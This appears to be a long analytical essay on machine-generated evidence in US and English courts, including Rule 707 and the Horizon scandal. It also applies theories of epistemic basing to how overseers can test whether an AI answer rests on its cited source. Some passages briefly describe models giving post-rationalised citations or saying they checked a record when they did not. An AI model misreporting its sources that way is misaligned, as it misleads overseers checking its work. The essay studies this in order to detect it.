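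The camera's report is itself a claim about the car and the light, so it fits none of these descriptions, and Roth would call the camera a source. The machines she counts as sources range from pendulum clocks to software that interprets mixed DNA samples, and she accepts that some are far riskier than others.

Roth wrote before chatbots were common, but her categories fit the bridge example fairly well. A program that copies a sentence from the archive record is close to a conduit for the clerk who wrote it. A language model that produces "1931" from its parametric memory is a source. A model that summarises the record is in between, because a reader has to trust both the clerk and the model.

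In place of the four hearsay dangers, Roth describes three "black box dangers". The first is that a machine's design may make it produce falsehoods, even though it does not forget or have a dishonest character. A camera supplier that earns a fee from each fine might set its software to count a late yellow as red. Machine learning can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The second danger is inarticulateness, Roth's term for imprecise or ambiguous output. The camera's "1.3 seconds" might refer to the moment the car crossed the line or the moment it reached the middle of the junction. The third is analytical error, for example if dirt on the lens leads the software to confuse the blue car with the van.

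Analytical error can be hard to detect from the output alone. When New York prosecutors charged Oral Hillary with murder, two rival DNA programs gave different results: TrueAllele's was inconclusive, while STRmix's implicated him. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated the program for its own work. He later acquitted Hillary.

Some courts and scholars say that the real speaker behind a machine's output is the person who programmed or operated it. Roth disagrees, because programmers influence the output much as teachers and textbooks influence a human expert, and nobody treats those as the only source of the expert's opinion. So a court should require a programmer or operator to testify only if jurors need that testimony to assess the black box dangers. Jurors don't always need it, and when they do, it is sometimes not enough. An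 expert who reads out a program's result without being able to explain it gives the jury the impression that somebody has examined the program.

### Safeguards instead of a general ban

Roth considers a ban on risky machine evidence, modelled on the hearsay rule, and rejects it for three reasons. First, the hearsay rule relies on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, which do not suit machines. Second, courts began using machines largely because human witnesses are unreliable, so a ban could leave them with worse evidence. Third, the hearsay rule is unpopular even when applied to people, because it excludes a lot of relevant evidence and many of its exceptions have little empirical support. The second reason is stronger for a thermometer than for a program that a company wrote for use in prosecutions and has never let outsiders test.

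Most of the safeguards Roth proposes are meant to give jurors enough information to judge the machine. Some apply long before a trial, such as software testing and design rules that bring in competing points of view. Others apply once a party plans to use the output. The other side might get access to the program to try different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical cases to an expert. It might also get records of the machine's earlier output, and the source code if it needs the code to examine the result properly. Roth would keep the authentication requirement and adapt the reliability test for experts to machines that do an expert's work. At trial, she would let the other side impeach the machine, and would consider special jury instructions and rules requiring corroboration.

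Roth also argues that a machine can be a "witness" against a defendant under the Sixth Amendment. Because a defendant cannot confront a machine face to face, she reinterprets the right of confrontation as a right to meaningfully impeach the source.

Of these safeguards, access to the running program is probably the most useful for examining a language model. Reading its source code would explain little about why it gave a particular answer, because most of its behaviour depends on weights learned in training. A lawyer with access to the running model could change one fact in the input and see whether the output changes, as an overseer could by editing the bridge's opening date in the archive record.

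### Proposed Rule 707

The federal rules require judges to check the reliability of AI when an expert witness relies on it, because Rule 702 covers the expert's opinion, but they do not clearly require this when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a facial recognition match presented to the jury by a witness who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A party might therefore avoid the reliability test by not calling an expert.

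The committee proposed a new Rule 707. The first version required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if that rule would have applied to the same opinion from a witness. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Judicial Conference of the United States published it in August 2025 in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate, Bankruptcy, Civil, and Criminal* (2025), with comments due by 16 February 2026.

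The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some commentators saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

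The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised a different worry, arguing that the rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. A rule on how to offer AI output without an expert might look like permission to do it. Roth, who testified at the January hearing, rejected this argument in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*: "the status quo already allows this." She is right about the existing rules, but parties might still use the option more often once a rule described it.

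The committee's redraft addresses that worry more directly. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, and it applies Rule 702's requirements to the output itself, including sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application. The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

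A draft note describes what judges would usually look at:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it; and
- how much the other side has learned about how and why it works.

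These questions are about whether a process is reliable. An ordinary witness to the crash needs only to have watched the junction. If the redraft applied to the camera, the van's driver would have to persuade the judge that the software is reliable and worked reliably on this occasion, not just that the camera pointed the right way.

When nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the draft note advises judges to find in most cases that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how developers trained the system and validation studies establish a low error rate. This allows a good track record to make up for a missing explanation. That is reasonable if the studies used cases like the one at trial, but much less so if they did not, because without an explanation it is hard to tell which differences matter.

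The committee did not extend the hearsay rule to AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Excluding a person's out-of-court statement may lead a party to bring that person to court. A machine cannot testify, so applying the hearsay ban to machines would permanently exclude most of their output. A reliability test can still push a party to produce evidence that the system works. The committee accepts that this does not fully replace cross-examination, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

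On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. The redraft differed so much from the published version that it would need a new round of public comment, and the committee wanted to hear from technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

### The October 2026 meeting and deepfakes

LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* describes the purpose of the October symposium as deciding whether Rule 707, and a second draft rule on deepfakes, are necessary at all. A deepfake is a convincing fake image or recording made with AI. The dispute over a deepfake is about whether it is what the party offering it says it is, whereas everyone agrees that a machine produced the camera's report and the dispute is about its reliability.

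*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) describes the panel that opened the meeting in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material.

To start an inquiry under draft Rule 901(c), a party that calls a video fake would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it with AI. The party offering the video would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness that the video shows what happened would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool someone who was there.

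The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could help a challenger, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the file. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. If people cannot recognise a fake by looking at it, a court has to ask where the file came from.

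Few American judges have had to deal with deepfake challenges so far. In a Federal Judicial Center survey in January 2026, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded reported one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also cites this figure. The survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. One respondent described a federal indictment in Texas that had relied on fabricated recordings from an informant, although nobody has established that AI produced them.

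Neither draft is in force, and they may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal law also limits hearsay to representations made by a person. The American redraft would require a party to prove that its system is reliable, but English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise.

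For a time, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal. It thought the requirement served little purpose, partly because most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from wrong data being entered. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts went back to the older presumption for mechanical instruments.

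At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, a new accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, had to use it. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence.

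Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, although the prosecution had no direct evidence that she had taken any money. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records and error reports without success. By the time of her trial the Post Office knew of a fault that affected about sixty branches, but it did not tell her lawyers.

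In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs could create false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof, leaving defendants to show that Horizon was wrong. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

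The presumption was only one of the causes. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose what it knew about the faults, and a Fujitsu engineer testified at Misra's trial, so her conviction did not rest on the presumption alone. But the presumption let prosecutors begin without proving that Horizon worked, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that could have rebutted it. The Law Commission's assumption that errors would be detectable also failed, since a false shortfall looks the same on the screen as one caused by theft.

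Even a very reliable system could have caused some of this. Suppose that 12,000 branches close their accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. It will be right 99.99 per cent of the time and still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If investigators look only at branches with shortfalls, all 14 will be among their suspects. The system's overall accuracy would then be of little help in judging whether a particular suspect took the money.

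In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that a party relying on a computer should first disclose its known faults, error logs and security audits. If these raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the output was reliable. The proposal would have given Misra's lawyers much of what they had asked for, and it would require little work when a system has a clean record.

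In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. This is close to Roth's distinction between sources and conduits, although she would count a photograph as a source. The consultation closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law.

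## What makes a belief rest on one reason and not another?

Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* opens with Anna and Barry, who are taking the same philosophy course. Both have done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, so both have strong evidence for their belief that they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Anna's belief seems better than Barry's, although her evidence is no stronger.

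Philosophers would say that Anna and Barry both have propositional justification, meaning they have good reasons to believe they will get an A. Only Anna has doxastic justification, because only she believes it for those reasons. The basing relation is this connection between her belief and her results, which is missing in Barry's case.

Courts mostly check whether a witness had a good basis for her belief, which is a weaker test than whether her belief rests on it. A witness who watched the junction will usually satisfy the personal knowledge rule, even if she now says the light was red mainly because Karl told her so. Support scores for AI answers have the same gap, because a system that answers from memory and adds citations afterwards passes them. Like Barry, the system has good evidence but doesn't base its answer on it, though memory is usually a better basis than his hope.

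Believing something for a good reason is not quite enough for doxastic justification. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter borrow an example of two jurors who both believe a defendant is guilty because of the same four facts. One juror sees that the facts make his guilt very likely. The other believes they do only because she consulted tea leaves. A language model could make a similar mistake by taking a date from the right document with a method that happens to work, such as always copying the first year on the page.

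### Reasons as causes

The most popular theory is that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief in the right way. The reason does not have to be the only cause, since people often believe something for several reasons.

In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri defends this theory by arguing that reasons make a difference. He imagines a juror who has followed the whole trial and has excellent evidence of guilt, but ignores it and decides by tossing a coin. Anyone who learned that the eyewitness testimony made no difference to the juror's belief, or to how strongly she held it, would conclude that the testimony was not her reason.

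Turri also describes Butch, a master butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye as reliably as a digital scale. Butch sees a slab on a scale that reads 25 pounds, and it also looks like 25 pounds to him. In the story, he believes it weighs 25 pounds for only one of these reasons. Something must explain which reason it is, and Turri thinks the best explanation is that only that reason caused the belief. A model whose memory and document both give 1931 is in much the same position as Butch.

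Causal theorists disagree about whether a belief can rest on a reason that no longer sustains it. Most people, for example, cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia. Their belief may rest on a forgotten schoolbook if an original cause is enough. But if the reason must still sustain the belief, it has to be something they still have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* suggests a feeling of certainty, which they have found reliable in the past.

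The recalling system raises the same question. Its answer goes back to documents in its training text, but it no longer has those documents, only weights that they helped to set. Finding out whether the original sources were any good requires looking at the documents, while finding out what the system is using now requires looking at the weights.

### Causes that are not reasons

A belief can have causes that are not reasons for it. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, becomes rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg, which leads him to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it is not his evidence for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and causal theories need some way to exclude such chains.

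According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes. A reason is a direct cause if changing it would change the belief while everything else that affects the belief stays the same. Seeing Sylvia is not a direct cause of the man's belief that his leg hurts, because if the pain stayed the same, he would believe it whether or not he had seen her.

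This also excludes some ordinary reasoning. If Sally draws a conclusion from her evidence and then infers a second conclusion from the first, McCain's theory implies that the second does not rest on her evidence. McCain replies that the second conclusion still depends on the evidence. An AI system that reads the archive record, writes the date in its notes and then answers from the notes would be in Sally's position. An overseer would presumably want to trace that answer back to the record.

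Turri's solution is that a reason must cause the belief through one of the person's cognitive habits, such as trusting their eyes or reasoning in a certain pattern. Nobody has a habit of believing that their leg hurts when they see Sylvia. But Ye gives the counterexample of Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class, and believes he is running when he runs. Joe therefore has a habit of believing he is running when he believes he is late, but being late is not his reason for thinking he is running.

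Ye proposes instead that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes the reason supports it. Joe doesn't think that being late is evidence that he is running, so this proposal excludes his case. But it may also exclude anyone who has no beliefs about evidence, which could include small children and perhaps language models. *Epistemic Reasons II* defends a less demanding version, in which the person only has to treat something as a reason. They can do this without the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat a mouse as prey without the concept of prey.

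Deviant causal chains can also occur in AI systems. Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened and is given an archive page that has "Founded 1931" in its letterhead. The model copies that year instead of reading the page's entry for the bridge. Deleting the page would change the answer, so the page caused it. But the answer doesn't rest on the entry, and it is correct only because the archive happened to be founded in the year the bridge opened.

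A document can also influence a model without giving it any reason for its answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how different kinds of evidence affect language models. The models were confident and accurate when given true evidence that fitted the question, but irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate. Under Bayesian updating, an irrelevant passage should change nothing. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a passage served as evidence just because it had an effect.

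### Lehrer's lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer described a case in which a belief seems to rest on a reason that does not cause it. A lawyer is defending a man charged with eight murders. The evidence indicates that the man committed the first seven, and everyone believes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then reexamines the evidence and finds a complicated but valid proof of this.

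The lawyer understands the proof. But the murders are so horrible that he badly wants to believe one man committed them all, and the proof alone could never have overcome that desire. Only his faith in the cards keeps him believing that his client is innocent. Lehrer thought the lawyer still knows this because of the proof. If Lehrer is right, and if this kind of knowledge has to rest on a good reason, then a belief can rest on a reason that neither produced it nor sustains it.

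Many causal theorists deny that the lawyer knows. Alvin Goldman wrote that if the lawyer believes solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say he has knowledge or even a justified belief. Turri agrees, but admits he has not found a plausible argument for this that does not assume its conclusion.

Robert Audi argued that the lawyer's belief in his client's innocence is true only by good fortune, as Korcz (1997) discusses in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*. If the cards had come out differently, the lawyer would have believed that his client was guilty. If the client had been guilty but the cards had come out the same, the lawyer would still have believed that his client was innocent. The lawyer would also have accepted other falsehoods from the cards, such as that the client's spouse was the murderer.

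Korcz replies that the story works just as well if the cards are completely reliable and the lawyer knows it. This removes the element of luck but weakens the example. A lawyer who knows that his cards are reliable has a good reason to believe them, so his being justified no longer shows that his belief rests on the proof.

Another problem is that the lawyer's state of mind is hard to imagine. As *Epistemic Reasons II* points out, Lehrer's example works only if the proof makes no difference to the lawyer's belief. If it helps to sustain the belief even slightly, a causal theorist can count it as one of the lawyer's reasons. A real lawyer who understood a proof of innocence would probably be influenced by it a little, or suspect that it contained a mistake.

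Bondy and Carter defend Lehrer's side with a simpler case. A lawyer reasons carefully from good evidence to the conclusion that her client is innocent, but brain scientists have prevented the evidence from having any effect on whether she believes that conclusion. They argue that she has still inferred her client's innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a belief from premises is enough for it to rest on them. They do not insist that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, because he could easily have drawn a different card.

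Which side is more convincing depends partly on why someone wants to know the basis of a belief. The lawyer can present his proof in court, and anyone who checks it will learn that his client is innocent, whatever convinced the lawyer himself. But he will rely on the cards again when he judges his next client, so that client has reason to distrust his opinion. Similarly, a post-rationalised citation can help an overseer check one answer but is little help in predicting how the system will answer the next question. For that prediction, it is more useful to know what caused the answer, which is what the causal theory treats as its basis.

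### What would have caused the belief

On a simple counterfactual theory, a belief rests on a reason if the person would have believed something different had the reason been different. Marshall Swain's theory is more complicated because he wanted it to cover Lehrer's lawyer. He held that a belief can also rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent and the person had still had both the reason and the belief. He called such a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant.

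If the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without ever consulting the cards, he could not have had such a strong desire to believe the opposite, because that desire would have stopped him. Without it, the proof would have convinced him. Swain's theory therefore implies that his actual belief rests on the proof.

Turri objects that something can meet Swain's condition without making any difference. In his example, Curt Schilling pitches for the Boston Red Sox and they win, while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. If Schilling had not pitched, Martinez would have, and the team would still have won, but Martinez did nothing to bring about the actual win.

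Joseph Tolliver found a different problem with Swain's theory. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate the period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She could also calculate the length from the period. If the measurement had not caused her belief about the length, her belief about the period would have caused it. The theory seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, although she worked out the period from the length. A defender could try to rule out the reverse calculation, but would then have to say which changes to the student's thinking the theory allows.

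Swain's theory would also be a poor guide to where an answer came from. If the late-citing system had no memory of the bridge, it would probably have taken the date from the archive record. On Swain's theory, its answer may therefore already rest on the record, which would make post-rationalised citations hard to distinguish from faithful ones.

### Taking something to be a good reason

According to doxastic theories, a belief rests on a reason if the believer takes it to be a good reason for the belief. In everyday cases, these theories give the same results as the causal theory. Bondy and Carter describe Sam, who has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95 per cent chance of rain. If Sam trusts the forecast and expects rain because of it, the forecast causes her belief and she also takes it to be a good reason. If she distrusts forecasts and woke up feeling sure that it would rain, the forecast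 doesn't cause her belief and she doesn't take it to be a good reason.

The theories disagree about Lehrer's lawyer. According to the doxastic theory, his belief rests on the proof because he recognises that the proof is good. The theory also easily explains why the man's belief about his leg does not rest on seeing Sylvia, since he does not think that seeing her is evidence about his leg.

But people can be wrong about their own reasons. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader tells him. When the leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this. It would be strange if this made his belief that it is raining rest on his belief in God. Turri adds the example of Martin, who thinks he has two good reasons to believe in life on other planets but is so exhausted that only one of them affects him.

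People can also believe something for a reason they would never mention. Korcz's example is Wiley, who has studied roadrunners so much that his head is full of images of them. He sees a blur cross a desert road, and because he knows that almost any small blur there is a roadrunner, he concludes that he saw one. Later he sincerely says that he saw the bird clearly, but his belief rests on the blur and his background knowledge.

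Korcz later proposed a causal-doxastic theory, in which either kind of connection can be enough. A belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it in an appropriate way and the person has not rejected that reason. It can also rest on a reason if the person takes it to be a good one, provided that this judgement comes from the reason and the belief. The second condition excludes Ezekiel, whose judgement came from his leader, but includes Lehrer's lawyer. Critics object that the theory just joins two different relations. Korcz answers that people can take account of evidence either by being moved by it or by reflecting on it.

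Ye's theory also has a causal and a doxastic element, but it requires both. On this theory, the lawyer's belief does not rest on the proof, because the proof does not cause it.

According to the dispositional theory, which Bondy (2017) explains in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason. This works for the Sylvia case, because the man would still believe that his leg hurt if he found out that he had seen someone else. It also excludes the lawyer, who would still trust the cards if he lost the proof. But Vahid argues in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation* that appealing to dispositions does not rule out deviant chains, and Joe seems to be an example. If he stopped believing that he was late, he would stop running and so stop believing that he was running.

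### What each theory would test in an AI system

Each theory suggests a different way to find out whether an AI answer rests on a particular source.

| Theory | Does the lawyer's belief rest on the proof? | Corresponding test of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | Intervene on the source's influence and see whether the answer changes |
| Simple counterfactual | No | Change what the source says |
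| Swain's counterfactual | Yes | Disable the memory and see whether the source would produce the answer |
| Doxastic | Yes | Ask the model whether the source is its reason |
| Korcz's causal-doxastic | Yes | Accept either an effect on the answer or a well-founded report |
| Ye's causal-doxastic | No | Check that the source has an effect because the model takes it to support the answer |
| Dispositional | No | Withdraw the source and see whether the model revises |

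Ideally, an overseer would intervene on the archive record by letting the model receive it but blocking its influence on the answer inside the network, leaving everything else unchanged. An overseer without access to the network could delete the record instead, but deletion also changes other things. Without a document, the model may decline to answer, even if it would have answered from memory with the record in place.

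Changing the record's content is more informative about deviant chains. If the overseer changes the bridge's entry to 1940 but not the letterhead, a model that reads the entry should answer "1940", while one that copies the letterhead will still answer "1931". The overseer can also reword the entry without changing its meaning. If the answer changes with the entry's meaning but not with its wording, it probably depends on the entry's content.

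Asking the model is the easiest test, but Wiley shows why even a sincere answer can be wrong. A language model's reports about its own confidence are also suspect as evidence, according to *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), because its training teaches it to mimic human language. The same training would lead it to say "I checked the archive record" where a person would say that, whether or not it used the record.

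To run the dispositional test, an overseer could tell the model that the archive has withdrawn the record and ask for the date again. If the answer rested on the record, the model should express doubt or fall back on another source. But a model that changes its answer whenever someone challenges it would do the same, so the overseer should also try withdrawing an irrelevant document. Starting a new conversation is also better, because otherwise the model can read "1931" in its earlier reply.

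### When memory and document agree

All of these tests are harder to interpret when the model's memory and the document give the same answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination if both sources are at work and either would have been enough alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the centre. The table would stay up without the centre leg, and also without the other four. A belief with two such reasons would normally rest on both, but a test that removes one reason at a time would suggest that it rests on neither.

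Suppose a model has the archive record, also remembers the bridge, and answers "1931". The answer may have come from both sources, from the record alone, or from the memory alone. In the last case, the record had no effect, like Martinez in the clubhouse. If the overseer deletes the record, the model can still answer "1931" from memory in all three cases.

Editing the record to 1940 makes it disagree with the model's memory and shows which source the model follows when they conflict. That may not be the source that produced the original answer. A model might answer from memory, check the record, and change its answer only if the two differ. It would switch to "1940" even though its original "1931" came from memory. A model that normally reads the record might also reject the edit as implausible and still answer "1931", which would wrongly suggest that its original answer came from memory.

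McCain's theory suggests switching off each source in turn to see whether the other is enough. Suppose a model gives the right year 2 per cent of the time with neither source, 90 per cent with memory alone, 96 per cent with the record alone and 99 per cent with both. Adding the record raises accuracy by 9 percentage points when the model has the memory and by 94 when it doesn't. Both figures correctly measure the record's contribution, under different conditions.

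We can average the two figures for each source, which gives 51.5 points for the record and 45.5 for the memory. Together these account for the whole increase from 2 to 99 per cent. This fits Turri's suggestion that basing might be a matter of degree. But the averages describe how the model performs over many runs, not what happened in the run that produced a particular answer. Turri also says that he has no clear intuitions about whether overdetermining causes make a difference.

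An overseer can rule out memory as the source of an answer by asking about invented bridges. But this only tests whether the model can use a record when it has nothing else. For a famous bridge, the model might still answer from memory instead of the record, and real questions are often about things that appeared in the training text.

Overdetermination may be harmless or even welcome for a single answer, since two agreeing sources are better than one if they are independent. But the model's memory could come from a web page that copied the archive record, in which case a clerk's mistake in the record would also appear in the model's memory.

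### Do language models have beliefs or reasons?

These theories are about believers, and whether language models believe anything is controversial. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems have no mental states but acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. On this view, a model cannot have a reason in the way Anna does, because it has no belief for the reason to support.

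Other philosophers leave the question open. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* concludes that it is at least plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Skill at a task such as spatial reasoning might be a sign of real confidence, or the model might just have learned statistical patterns that help it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that a representation inside a model must meet to count as belief-like. One condition is that the model uses the representation to produce its output, so finding that the network stores the right date would not be enough to establish a belief.

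Even if models have beliefs, they may not hold them for reasons. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models lack the basing relation. He had models optimise software and choose settings for machine learning, and compared how well their actions worked with how accurately they explained them. In the software task, where the models could observe little of what affected the results, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. In the machine-learning task, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were coherent in both tasks.

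These results are a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as a sign of competence, but they are weaker evidence about basing. Doctors once opened windows to clear out the "bad air" they blamed for disease. Their theory was false, but it was still their reason for acting. A model could also act on a mistaken explanation. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to change the explanation and see whether the action changed.

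What a model's belief rests on may also depend on how the model reaches its conclusion. According to the forum post *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a model that answers immediately typically draws on the answers people gave in relevant training documents rather than weighing evidence. If it writes out its reasoning first, the written steps are more likely to determine the answer. This looks more like believing for a reason, although the steps must influence the answer, not just precede it.

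Much of the theory still applies if we replace "belief" with "output". The distinction between propositional and doxastic justification becomes one between what supports an output and what the output is based on. The causal and simple counterfactual theories need little change, because an overseer can measure whether a document affects an output without deciding whether the model believes that output. The dispositional theory becomes a claim about when the model revises its output. Bell similarly suggests treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers in order to answer particular questions, without claiming that they are.

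The doxastic theory is harder to apply to AI models than the causal theory, because taking something to be a good reason is a state of mind. The obvious substitute is a second output naming the model's source, but that output has its own causes, which may have nothing to do with the first answer. Lehrer's lawyer is also less of a problem for the causal theory when it is applied to models, because the argument that the lawyer's belief rests on the proof depends on his seeing that the proof is valid.

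The less demanding idea of treating something as a reason is easier to apply to a model. A model could count as treating archive records as reasons for dates if, across many bridges, its answers change with the relevant entries but not with letterheads or wording. But this describes a general tendency, so it cannot show whether the record or the model's memory produced a particular answer of "1931".

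## Is a generally reliable source a good enough basis for a particular claim?

Suppose a model answers questions about bridges from its parametric memory and is right 95 times in 100. When it answers that a certain bridge opened in 1931, an overseer could accept the date because of that track record, even though the model looked up nothing about that bridge. Since the 1970s, lawyers and philosophers have debated the similar question of whether a court may find against someone on statistics alone.

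### The gatecrasher and the Blue Bus

L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. There were no tickets, and nobody remembers who paid. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him. The probability that he sneaked in is 50.1 per cent, and a civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. But if the organisers can win this case, they can win the other 999 on the same evidence. At £10 a head, they would collect £10,000 in court on top of the £4,990 they took at the gate, and 499 people would pay twice.

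In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) change the numbers so that only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Each spectator is now 99 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, but it still seems wrong to convict one of them for that reason alone. Convicting someone on video evidence with the same chance of error would seem acceptable.

The other standard example is the Blue Bus. *Legal Probabilism* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind. The Blue Bus Company owns 80 per cent of the buses in town and the Red Bus Company owns the rest, so the probability that a Blue Bus hit her is 80 per cent. In a second town, the two companies own equal numbers of buses, but a witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time testifies that the bus was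 blue, so the probability is again 80 per cent.

Many people would find against the company on the witness's word but not on the company's market share. Gary Wells (1992) found this difference among trial judges as well as other participants, even though they thought the company about equally likely to be responsible in both cases. Most also refused to find against the company when tyre tracks matched most of its buses and few of its rival's.

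It helps to follow 100 accidents in each town:

| | Market share alone | Witness, equal fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents caused by Blue and by Red | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 |
| Findings against Blue | 100, of which 20 are wrong | 50, of which 10 are wrong |
| Findings against Red | None | 50, of which 10 are wrong |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |

Both courts make 20 mistakes, but in the market-share town every mistake is at Blue's expense, and Red never pays for the 20 people its buses injure.

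### A causal link to the fact

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that market share lacks a causal connection to the accident. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Jurors who find a defendant liable do more than estimate a probability, because officials will act on their verdict.
2. It is unjust to impose liability if the verdict would be true only by luck.
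3. To avoid this kind of luck, jurors need evidence that guarantees the fact by being causally connected to it in an appropriate way.
4. Market share has no such connection to the question of whose bus it was.
5. A verdict based only on market share is therefore unjust, even if it is true.

In Thomson's own example, a company called Red Cab runs six of the ten cabs in town. A witness's report that the cab looked red would be connected to the accident, because the cab's colour would explain the report. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also be connected, because it would explain the accident. Some statistics are connected to a particular case too. If an employer's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, an intention to discriminate might explain both that difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

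One objection is that witnesses make mistakes, so their testimony guarantees nothing. Thomson replies that jurors need only be sure enough that they have a guarantee, which in a civil case means thinking it more likely than not. But a juror who is 80 per cent sure of having a guarantee is as likely to be wrong as one who relies on an 80 per cent market share, so the bus company seems to have no reason to prefer the first juror. The fourth premise is also disputable. A company that puts more buses on the road makes it more likely that one of them will hit somebody, so fleet size is arguably among the causes of the accident.

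Thomson's idea still helps distinguish two things that can look like memory in a model. The model may have learned the date from a text about this bridge, so that a causal chain runs from the opening, through the text, to the model's weights. Or it may have learned only that many bridges in the region date from about 1931. An average of 95 per cent could combine many answers of the first kind with some of the second.

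### Sensitivity and incentives

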